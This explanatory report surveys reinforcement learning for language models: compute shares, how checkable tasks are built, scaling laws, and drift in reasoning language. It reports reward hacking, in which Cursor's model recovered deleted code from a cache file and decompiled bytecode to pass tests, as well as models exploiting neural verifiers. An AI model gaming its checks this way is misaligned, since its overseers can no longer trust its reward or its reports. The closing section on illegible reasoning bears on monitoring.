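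| Aug. 2025 | GPT-5 | Less total training compute than GPT-4.5 | Compute of the final run | Epoch AI, estimate |
| Sept. 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 beyond the base model, about 5% | Money | DeepSeek, via Scientific American |
| Dec. 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training over 10% of pretraining | "Cost" | DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Feb. 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Post-training exceeds the base model's pretraining | "Compute" | Cursor |
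| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 85% in additional training and RL | "Compute" | Cursor |

### Tasks that a program can check

To use this much compute, developers need a large supply of tasks that the model can sometimes solve and that a verifier can score reliably. Mathematics and programming came first because an answer key or a set of tests is enough to score the model's work. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as verifiers for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such a verifier's mistakes during long training. xAI says it extended Grok 4's checkable tasks from mostly mathematics and code to many other fields.

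Tasks such as repairing software also need an environment in which the model can act. Kourabi and Patel explain how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, builds environments from work programmers have already done. It starts with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 projects. A language model writes installation instructions for each one, and the system runs the project's tests before and after the programmer's change. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterward and no other test breaks. About 21,000 tasks, or 5 percent, remain.

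SWE-smith, a related system, gets more tasks from each project by adding bugs to working code. It might prompt a model to introduce a subtle error, or automatically swap the two branches of a conditional. It keeps the bugs that make at least one test fail.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the most detailed published account of such tasks from a developer in this group:

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
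|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

About 95 percent of the tasks use real tools or code, but models wrote the prompts for 64 percent of them. For a search task, one copy of the model picks an obscure subject from web pages, researches it and writes a question with an answer. Several other copies try to answer it, and another checks the answers. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is right and all the others are wrong.

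A model creates the general tasks almost entirely on its own. It receives a category, such as planning a trip, and collects relevant data from the internet into a database. It writes tools for looking up the data, then a simple task, a program that solves it and one that checks solutions. The solving program can use only the tools, so it can't read answers directly from the database. If its solution fails the check, the model revises one of the two programs. The model then makes the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary.

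In the published example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. If each city has ten hotels, ten restaurants and ten attractions, choosing a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction gives 9,000 possible days in each city and more than 700 billion three-day combinations for any given set of cities, though checking one plan takes only a few lookups.

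DeepSeek then had its model attempt each task 100 times and discarded the tasks it never solved, since GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. This left 1,827 environments. In a sample of 50 tasks, the model that wrote them solved 12 percent, and the best closed model solved 62 percent. A model can therefore create tasks that it usually can't solve, as long as it can write a correct check.

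Tasks also become too easy as a model improves. During training, Cursor's Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its problems, so the company selected and created harder ones as training went on. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, a model removes a feature from a working program while leaving the rest functional, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The feature's original tests serve as the verifier.

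The model sometimes found ways around this. In one case it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Both times it earned the same reward as if it had written the code from an understanding of the task, so even automatic tests need monitoring.

People still do much of the work of supplying tasks. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell RL environments. A copy of a website on which a model can practice often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Contractors in finance, medicine and law write tasks, expected solutions and most of the grading rubrics. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (February 2026), Kantrowitz reports that Scale AI, a data supplier, says more than half of its training work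 involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure covers one supplier's projects and does not measure compute, but it indicates that human labor has shifted toward deciding what models should accomplish and how to judge the results. That work gives a model less information than human-written text does.

### Hardware and software for long attempts

RL also depends on generating attempts efficiently, and attempts have become very long. For Composer 2.5, they can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A chip has to keep a record of each attempt's earlier tokens in memory, so it can generate fewer long attempts at once, and its utilization falls.

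Newer hardware helps mainly because it has more memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, and a leading model of 2025 probably filled most of that or didn't fit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips with a total of about 13 terabytes, so it can hold a larger model along with many long attempts. This should narrow the efficiency gap between RL and pretraining. A claim of equal GPU time on the newer systems would then imply more RL in FLOP than the same claim did for Grok 4.

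Developers have also changed the models. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention, in which a small component that needs little compute selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the main attention mechanism processes only those. At the end of a 128,000-token context, the main mechanism processes about a sixtieth as many tokens as it would without sparse attention, though the small component still has to process all the earlier tokens.

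Attempts also take different amounts of time, so many chips would sit idle if training waited for the slowest one. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a system in which some machines generate attempts while others train on those already finished. The generating machines receive updated parameters in the middle of an attempt, so its last tokens may come from a slightly newer model than its first. The system keeps the chips busy, but the model learns partly from the output of older versions of itself, which can make training unstable.

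Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to these mismatches. Small differences between the generating and training software can send the same token to different experts, and training then adjusts parameters that didn't produce the token. DeepSeek and Cursor both record which experts handled each token during generation and use the same ones in training, which DeepSeek found crucial for stability.

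### What the ratios leave out

All these ratios, where they are clear at all, describe the training of a finished model. That is a small part of what developers spend on research computing. Denain and Wu estimated the share that went to the final training runs of released models:

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
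| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, combine spending from their stock-market filings with estimates of what each released model took to train. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video generator whose compute is very uncertain, and without its video models the share is about 12 percent. The percentages are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often.

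The rest of the money paid for experiments, models that the companies never released and the generation of synthetic data. Nobody outside the companies knows how it was divided. If OpenAI had used a tenth of its remaining $4.5 billion to generate data, it would have spent nearly as much on that as on all its final runs. A ratio of RL to pretraining would not include any of the spending on data generation.

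The number of operations needed to generate pretraining text is easier to bound. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it if the generating model and the trained model are the same size, so generation adds about a third to the compute for each synthetic token. It may add more in GPU time. Epoch AI raises the harder question of whether to also count the compute used to train the generating model. If so, some of the same pretraining would be counted for every model trained on that model's output.

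Fine-tuning can also pass the effects of one model's RL to another. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra performed about as well as R1 and o1, although its own RL took less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the figure was less than 0.01 percent, and its RL attempts totaled an estimated 460 million tokens. Epoch AI points out that before RL, Nvidia's model had learned from reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft's from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The percentages count only the two models' own RL, and much of the RL that shaped how they reason took place at DeepSeek and OpenAI.

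## How the returns to reinforcement learning compare with those to pretraining, 2025 to 2026

The best split of compute between RL and pretraining depends on how much the model improves with the next unit of compute spent on each, and an equal split has no special value for a developer. Researchers tried to estimate these gains in several ways in 2025 and 2026. Most of the estimates suggest that a developer that pays for both stages does best with less compute for RL than for pretraining, but they rely on small models, guesses or charts with missing numbers.

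### How much information a reward carries

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model can get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. Ord measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

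In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Each one provides at most about 16 bits of information, enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. The figure falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. Late in training, when the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, Ord puts it at about 3 bits. The K2 flagship's final loss of 0.98 would be only 1.4 bits, so 3 may be a little high for recent models.

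In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model gets one result for a whole attempt. If its chance of success is p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds a tenth of the time, and 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

Ord applies this to the long tasks used by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million output tokens would be enough for such a task. Training on it would yield at most one bit per million generated tokens, while pretraining on a million tokens yields about 3 million bits. A token takes a similar number of operations in both stages, so RL provides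 on the order of a millionth as much information per FLOP. For the attempts of about 10,000 tokens that were typical when o1 appeared, pretraining's advantage was a factor of tens of thousands.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that the gap is wider in GPU time because RL has to generate its text. Dwarkesh Patel writes on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that each RL sample also carries less information for most of training. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of one in 100,000. Reading that answer in pretraining gives the model nearly 17 bits of information. In RL, its attempt will almost certainly fail and provide almost no information.

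The 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL training could have given it at most 5.3 million bits of information about whether its answers were right, which is less than a megabyte. Pretraining its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 3 bits per token, provided about eight million times as much. If capability depended only on the number of bits, RL of this kind would have had no noticeable effect, but it works well.

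RL likely works in part because some bits are far more useful than others. Ord notes that much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while success or failure at a task nearly always matters. Hacker News commenter bogtog quotes Patel's phrase "Fewer bits, sure, but very valuable bits" and suggests that a model can learn a little about many decisions from one reward. RL can also build on what the base model can already do. If the model can already use a thousand methods, selecting the right one takes only about ten bits.

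Ord also stresses that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that giving credit for partial success could raise the limit for RL. He thinks RL succeeds because it produces great skill in a narrow area. DeepMind's Go program was superhuman but couldn't play tic-tac-toe, and training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no one at the laboratory had in mind, so Ord expects RL to bring fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. If this hypothesis is right, a developer that wants a broad model has a reason to keep training on human text even when RL gives better scores on the tasks it targets.

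### From slopes to budgets

Information counts also can't show how quickly a model improves with more RL. If RL were a million times less efficient throughout training, it would take more compute to start improving the model, but each further tenfold increase in compute could still help just as much. Ord estimated this rate of improvement separately in *How well does RL scale*.

He started with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots o1's AIME score against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer, known as inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each appears to cover a factor of 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while more RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line was about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent would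 take roughly 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

Two earlier estimates suggest that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the typical step from one GPT model to the next up to GPT-4. Based on Ord's slopes, matching that step with RL would take a millionfold increase in RL training compute. The millionfold figure combines several rough estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

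RL was still a bargain at first because developers had used so little of it. The cost of ten times more RL depends on how much a model already has:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

Ord concluded that developers can scale up RL cheaply only until it uses about as much compute as pretraining. He also argued that most of RL's benefit comes from letting models use longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one early example, and that developers pay for those tokens every time someone uses the model.

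Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but argues that the cost doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because its tokens cost more, the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs in general fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

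Epoch AI is also skeptical of the 10,000-fold figure, because it comes from a few points on charts with unlabeled axes. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, and better methods may since have made the slope steeper. If the slope doubled, the same improvement would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more.

Slopes like these imply a way to divide a budget. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves the score by a points and a tenfold increase in RL compute improves it by b points. The gain from one more FLOP is then proportional to a/C_pre for pretraining and to b/C_RL for RL, where C_pre and C_RL are the amounts already used. If one gain is larger, moving compute to that stage helps. The best split is where they are equal:

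C_RL / C_pre = b / a

An equal split is therefore best only if a tenfold increase in RL improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Ord doesn't propose a split, but on his figures it takes six tenfold increases in RL to match two in pretraining, so b/a is one third and RL should get 25 percent of the budget. If the RL slope were twice as steep, RL should get 40 percent. These are shares of whatever the developer has to pay for. If that is GPU time, and RL performs a third as many FLOP per GPU-hour as pretraining, 25 percent of the time is only 10 percent of the FLOP.

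The same rule explains why some developers might put more into RL than into pretraining. A shortage of good human text would make additional pretraining less valuable, since a model learns less from repeated pages than from new ones. A company such as Cursor, which builds on another developer's base model, doesn't pay for the original pretraining and doesn't need to balance it against RL. A developer focused mainly on one kind of task, such as programming, may also get more from RL than a developer of a general model.

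### The sigmoid law of reinforcement learning

A constant gain for every tenfold increase in RL can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100 percent of its tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises.

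The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and measured progress on 1,000 held-back problems, with 16 attempts at each. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 training steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results for the rest of the run. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

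These predictions are useful, but they extrapolate by a factor of only two or three, while laboratories want to extrapolate by a factor of ten or a hundred. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, when progress was less regular. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

In one set of fits, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the team's final method. With that exponent, a model makes 10 percent of its possible gain by a third of the midpoint compute, 90 percent by three times the midpoint and 99 percent by ten times. Beyond that, more RL on the same tasks adds almost nothing, even if the model has had little RL compared with its pretraining. OpenAI's curves rose much more gradually, over a 10,000-fold range of compute, perhaps because OpenAI changed the tasks or the model between o1 and o3.

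The ceiling depends on the method. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Many other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Epoch AI cites this work as evidence that methods matter, because ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's.

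A better base model also raised the performance ceiling. The mixture-of-experts model exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with one-sixth of the RL compute. But Khatri and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining, and they left a scaling law covering both pretraining and RL to future work.

### A joint law from chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits such a law to small models that play chess. Varying both pretraining and reinforcement learning in a large language model would be extremely expensive. Models with only millions of parameters can play chess reasonably well, and a program can check every move.

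The pretraining data was about 54 billion tokens of chess games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens, one each for the piece, its starting square, its destination square and any special feature such as check. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to reason before moving. The reasoning, which contains no words, lists several possible continuations of the game that one of the pretrained models had sampled, and ends with a choice among them. Finally, the researchers used GRPO to train the models on 62,300 puzzles, each with one correct line of play. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move in the line and 0 if it made any mistake.

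The RL experiments covered models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. RL began after different amounts of pretraining, giving 36 combinations of model size and pretraining. The researchers could therefore compare models that used the same total compute but divided it differently between pretraining and RL.

On small compute budgets, pretraining mattered most. RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model, even with the extra compute freed by stopping pretraining early. Once a model predicted human games well, further pretraining added less and RL became a better use of compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew.

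Those results are for pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in a single attempt. RL improved pass@16, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, much less. The smallest model's pass@16 rose quickly and then slowly. For the larger models, it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining often helped more than RL. The best split between pretraining and RL therefore depends on how people will use the model. If a verifier can pick out one good answer from many, more of the budget should go to pretraining.

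Shen and colleagues summarized the pass@1 results on puzzles of medium difficulty in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss on human games the model hasn't seen, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the expected score at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The fitted form of f is approximately

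f(L) = 0.03 + 130 · e^(−12.85 L)

By this formula, lowering the pretraining loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the expected score after RL from 24 to 43 percent. The slope g depends mostly on the amount of pretraining data. The team refitted the law repeatedly, leaving out a different model size each time. Across these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

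Better prediction of human games thus led to better puzzle solving after RL, and pretraining on more human games made RL more productive. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to approach a ceiling. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 percent and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. These models were very different from AlphaZero, which needed no human games. They had far less compute, learned from a fixed set of puzzles and had no built-in search.

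The team used the law to find the best split and model size for each budget. The share of RL rose from about 20 percent when the best size was 50 million parameters to about 28 percent when it was 680 million. This range is narrower than the 5 to 32 percent for a single model, probably because a larger model can make use of more pretraining. By the rule for slopes, a share of 28 percent means ten times more pretraining was still worth about 2.6 times as much as ten times more RL. The 28 percent share is close to the 25 percent that follows from Ord's figures, but the evidence is so different that this may be a coincidence.

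Part of the pattern also appeared in a model trained on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions along the way. They fine-tuned each version on worked solutions and then trained it with RL on about 25,000 problems. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster. The experiment supports the link between the stages, but it doesn't support the 20 to 28 percent range because it used one model size and didn't look for the best split.

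### Why the law doesn't extend to the largest models

The fit was good within the range of the experiments. When the team left out each of the 36 runs in turn and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When the team left out all the runs of the largest model, the error grew to nearly 5 points, though that model was only about three times the size of the next largest.

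The largest laboratories use far more compute than the chess experiments, in which RL used up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. The outside estimate for Grok 4's pretraining is three million times that. Under the law, each tenfold increase in RL compute also brings the same gain. This reasonably describes the middle of an S-shaped curve but not its end, and if extended far enough, the law would predict that a model solves more than 100% of the puzzles.

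In chess pretraining, the part of the loss due to limited data also falls faster than in language, in proportion to T^−0.68 compared with about T^−0.28 in the estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues. The balance between the stages could therefore shift at a very different budget in language. Chess is simpler to learn and to score than most tasks for language models, because the chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, need no knowledge of the world and have a perfect verifier.

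The predicted score hardly changes near the best split, so a developer could move some way from it with little effect on the score. During fine-tuning, the researchers also failed to apply an intended adjustment for longer inputs, and they later found that applying it improved the fine-tuned models, especially the smaller ones. The finding that the best RL share rises with budget is therefore more believable than any particular percentage, though even the rise is uncertain far outside the range they tested.

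### Adding the cost of serving users

Neither law includes the cost of running the finished model. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips, took that cost into account in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that developers should split their compute spending about equally among pretraining, RL and serving users. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, has invested in MatX.

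Pope reasons that more training can make a smaller or less heavily used model good enough, so serving costs fall as training costs rise. The total is often lowest near the point where the two costs are equal. This holds exactly when they vary as x and 1/x, but not in general. If the second cost varies as 1/x², the total is lowest when the first cost is twice the second. On the podcast, Patel suggested half for serving and a quarter each for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Pope accepted that split as equally valid.

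Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study notes on the lecture, converts equal costs into tokens. Pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, RL between two and six, and serving two. The notes use three for RL and assume that generating text uses the chips a third as efficiently as pretraining does:

6 · D_pre = 3 · 3 · D_RL = 2 · 3 · D_serve

The number of parameters cancels out, so a developer should pretrain on about as many tokens as users will receive from the model, and on 1.5 times as many as the model generates for RL. RL would then use a third as many FLOP as pretraining.

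Pope then guessed that a leading model produces 50 million tokens a second and stays in use for two months, for a total of more than 200 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, so 200 trillion would be a hundred times more training data than the rule recommends. The guesses may be far too high, since 200 trillion tokens is several times the size of the largest disclosed corpora and about two thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate of the effective stock of human text.

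The direction of the argument is more reliable than the numbers. Developers already overtrain smaller models so that serving users takes less compute. Heavy RL gives them another reason to do so, because a smaller model also uses less compute on each RL attempt. More RL can therefore increase the number of pretraining tokens developers want per parameter while reducing pretraining's share of total compute.

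### Sharpening or discovery

The right amount of RL also depends on whether it can find solutions that were out of the model's reach before, which would justify using more compute for it. RL might only make the model more likely to use solutions it could already find, which researchers call sharpening. In that case, pretraining limits what the final model can do.

According to Shen and colleagues, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that RL sharpens abilities the base model already has. They compared models before and after RL and found that, with many attempts at each problem, the base models solved at least as many problems as the RL-trained ones.

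A model with a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 20 percent and its pass@16 is 97 percent. Now suppose RL raises the chance to 90 percent on the first problem but lowers it to 1 percent on the second. The average pass@1 more than doubles, to 45.5 percent, but the average pass@16 falls to 57 percent because the model now usually fails the second problem even with 16 attempts.

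Other researchers reported that RL does more than sharpen abilities the base model already has. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Yiyou Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

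A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so in the chess experiments Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every legal move before and after RL, by sampling 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle. They counted how often RL raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three, brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5 percent, or raised the probability of a wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

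On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favored. On harder ones, it more often strengthened correct moves that had been rare, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. Each side of the dispute therefore describes a real effect of RL, and the balance between them depends on the puzzle's difficulty. Together, these effects also explain how pass@1 could rise while pass@16 barely moved.

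The researchers also tested whether sharpening alone could account for the changes. Pure sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power α and rescale the results:

π_RL(move) ∝ π_SFT(move)^α, with α > 1

Here π_SFT is the model's move probabilities after fine-tuning, and π_RL is those probabilities after RL. Under this formula, RL makes likely moves more likely but never changes their order, so it can't make a rare correct move more likely than a common wrong one. The formula fitted only moderately well, and the best value of α varied a lot between positions.

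However, the earlier model could already find many of these rare moves, since a move with a 4 percent chance on each attempt has a 48 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. A stricter test would look for solutions that the earlier model never produced in thousands of attempts.

RL could still reach such solutions by improving their parts separately. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time, so it finds the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If RL on easier problems raised the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model would find the whole solution about a third of the time. RL would have improved steps the base model could already take, and the result would be a solution the base model almost never finds. This fits Yuan and colleagues' account, though the chess models made little progress of this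 kind. After RL they considered more alternatives at each point but didn't look further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines longer than five moves.

The chess experiments can't show whether RL would lead a model to ideas that people lack. The models began with patterns from human games, and they had to reproduce a known solution to earn the reward, whereas AlphaZero only had to win.

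## How reinforcement learning changes the language in which models reason, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the chess models, which reasoned in lists of moves, language models reason mostly in words. An RL reward for the final answer doesn't require them to keep using those words in the usual way. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some models' reasoning mixed languages, used invented shorthand or made no apparent sense, while other models' reasoning stayed readable through RL.

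### Why the wording is free to drift

Let x be a question, y its correct answer and z a chain of thought. The model π earns an expected reward of

R = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes z, and the second is the probability that it then gives the right answer. Neither depends on whether a person could read z. If a model wrote "illusions" wherever it now writes "therefore", and the word had the same effect on the rest of its output, its reward wouldn't change.

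GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so even an odd word that contributed nothing to the result becomes more or less likely. These changes cancel on average, but not exactly over a limited number of attempts, so the word's frequency can drift, much as word frequencies do when models train repeatedly on their own output.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance between a model and human writers:

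LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for question x. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly the model predicts what people write. Sullivan and Koller prove that RL with a reward only for correct answers allows unlimited drift. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift, because a model that moved too far from its training examples would predict them worse. The researchers stress that their proofs don't show that RL causes drift.

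Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance. The proof doesn't establish that conclusion, because their measure counts the absence of human mistakes as drift. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10 percent of the time. A model that reasons in the same plain English but errs once in a million attempts has a divergence of about 1.1 nats (natural-log units), and one that errs once in a trillion has about 2.4. The divergence grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even if every sentence stays readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that attached right answers to people's usual reasoning would have changed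 what the reasoning means. They haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally.

### What holds it in place

A base model mostly writes like a person, so the reasoning that RL first reinforces mostly sounds human. According to Sullivan and Koller, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) argue that RL also tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If a model can already solve a problem in plain English, RL puts little pressure on it to change its language much.

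The penalty for moving away from a reference model is a weaker restraint, at least at DeepSeek's settings. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a coefficient of 0.001, so a divergence of 1 nat lowers the training objective by only 0.001, while the advantages that drive learning are typically around 1. DeepSeek also regularly replaced the reference model with the current version of the model in training, so the penalty applied to R1-Zero's movement within each of 26 short, successive stretches, and never to its total distance from the base model.

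R1-Zero's language changed during this training. The word "wait" was nearly absent from its reasoning at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Ten such words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", together became five to seven times as frequent. These are ordinary words for checking one's work, so their more frequent use left the reasoning readable.

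R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it harder to follow. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on both languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for language consistency during reinforcement learning. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing increased during training without this reward. Adding the reward kept the model's language consistent, left its mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered its coding score.

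The loss in performance was therefore small, but the reward is a crude measure of readability. It counts the proportion of words in the target language, so a string of unrelated English words would get the highest possible score. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so doing so isn't clearly a departure from human writing.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a way to keep a model's reasoning close to that of its starting version without specifying what the reasoning should look like. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, on competition mathematics. During training, the model wrote each attempt together with a frozen copy of its starting version, and a coin flip determined which of them wrote each word. GRPO updated only the model in training, and only on the words it had written.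 To earn rewards, that model had to write reasoning the weaker frozen copy could continue.

Working alone, the tandem-trained model did about as well as one trained with ordinary GRPO. When each model alternated single reasoning steps with the frozen copy, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8 percent of its solo pass@4 score, and the GRPO model kept 94.3 percent. Adding a penalty to GRPO for moving away from the frozen copy didn't give the same combination of performance and compatibility. On this task, closer agreement with the starting model didn't clearly reduce performance, although Sullivan and Koller's theorem might suggest that it would.

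The experiment also shows that ordinary GRPO had changed the model's language only slightly. The frozen copy's average loss on the GRPO model's reasoning was 0.129 nats per token, or a typical probability of 88 percent for each token. For the tandem-trained model, the loss was 0.118. Since a divergence can't exceed this kind of loss, ordinary GRPO had moved the model by at most about 0.13 nats per token. The frozen copy predicted the GRPO model's reasoning too well for that model to have developed a private language. However, the largest developers train much bigger models on harder tasks, and the language may change more there.

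### Strange reasoning in the leading models

The strangest examples come from OpenAI's models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published reasoning from o3 with odd vocabulary. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Sullivan and Koller reproduce GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, in which "Ear illusions" appears shortly before an ordinary remark about the final steps of some code. People picked these passages because they were odd, so they don't show how common such language is.

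In 2025, Arun Jose studied illegible reasoning in several leading reasoning models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports that he used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. Sullivan and Koller report that he found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing them considerably reduced performance. They infer that the passages were useful to the models.

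That inference is plausible, but removing the illegible passages changes several things at once. It may delete an intermediate result that appears among the odd words, it reduces the computation the model does before answering, and it may leave a kind of text the model never saw in training. Replacing the passages with plain-English versions, and separately with equally long passages of random words, would help separate these effects.

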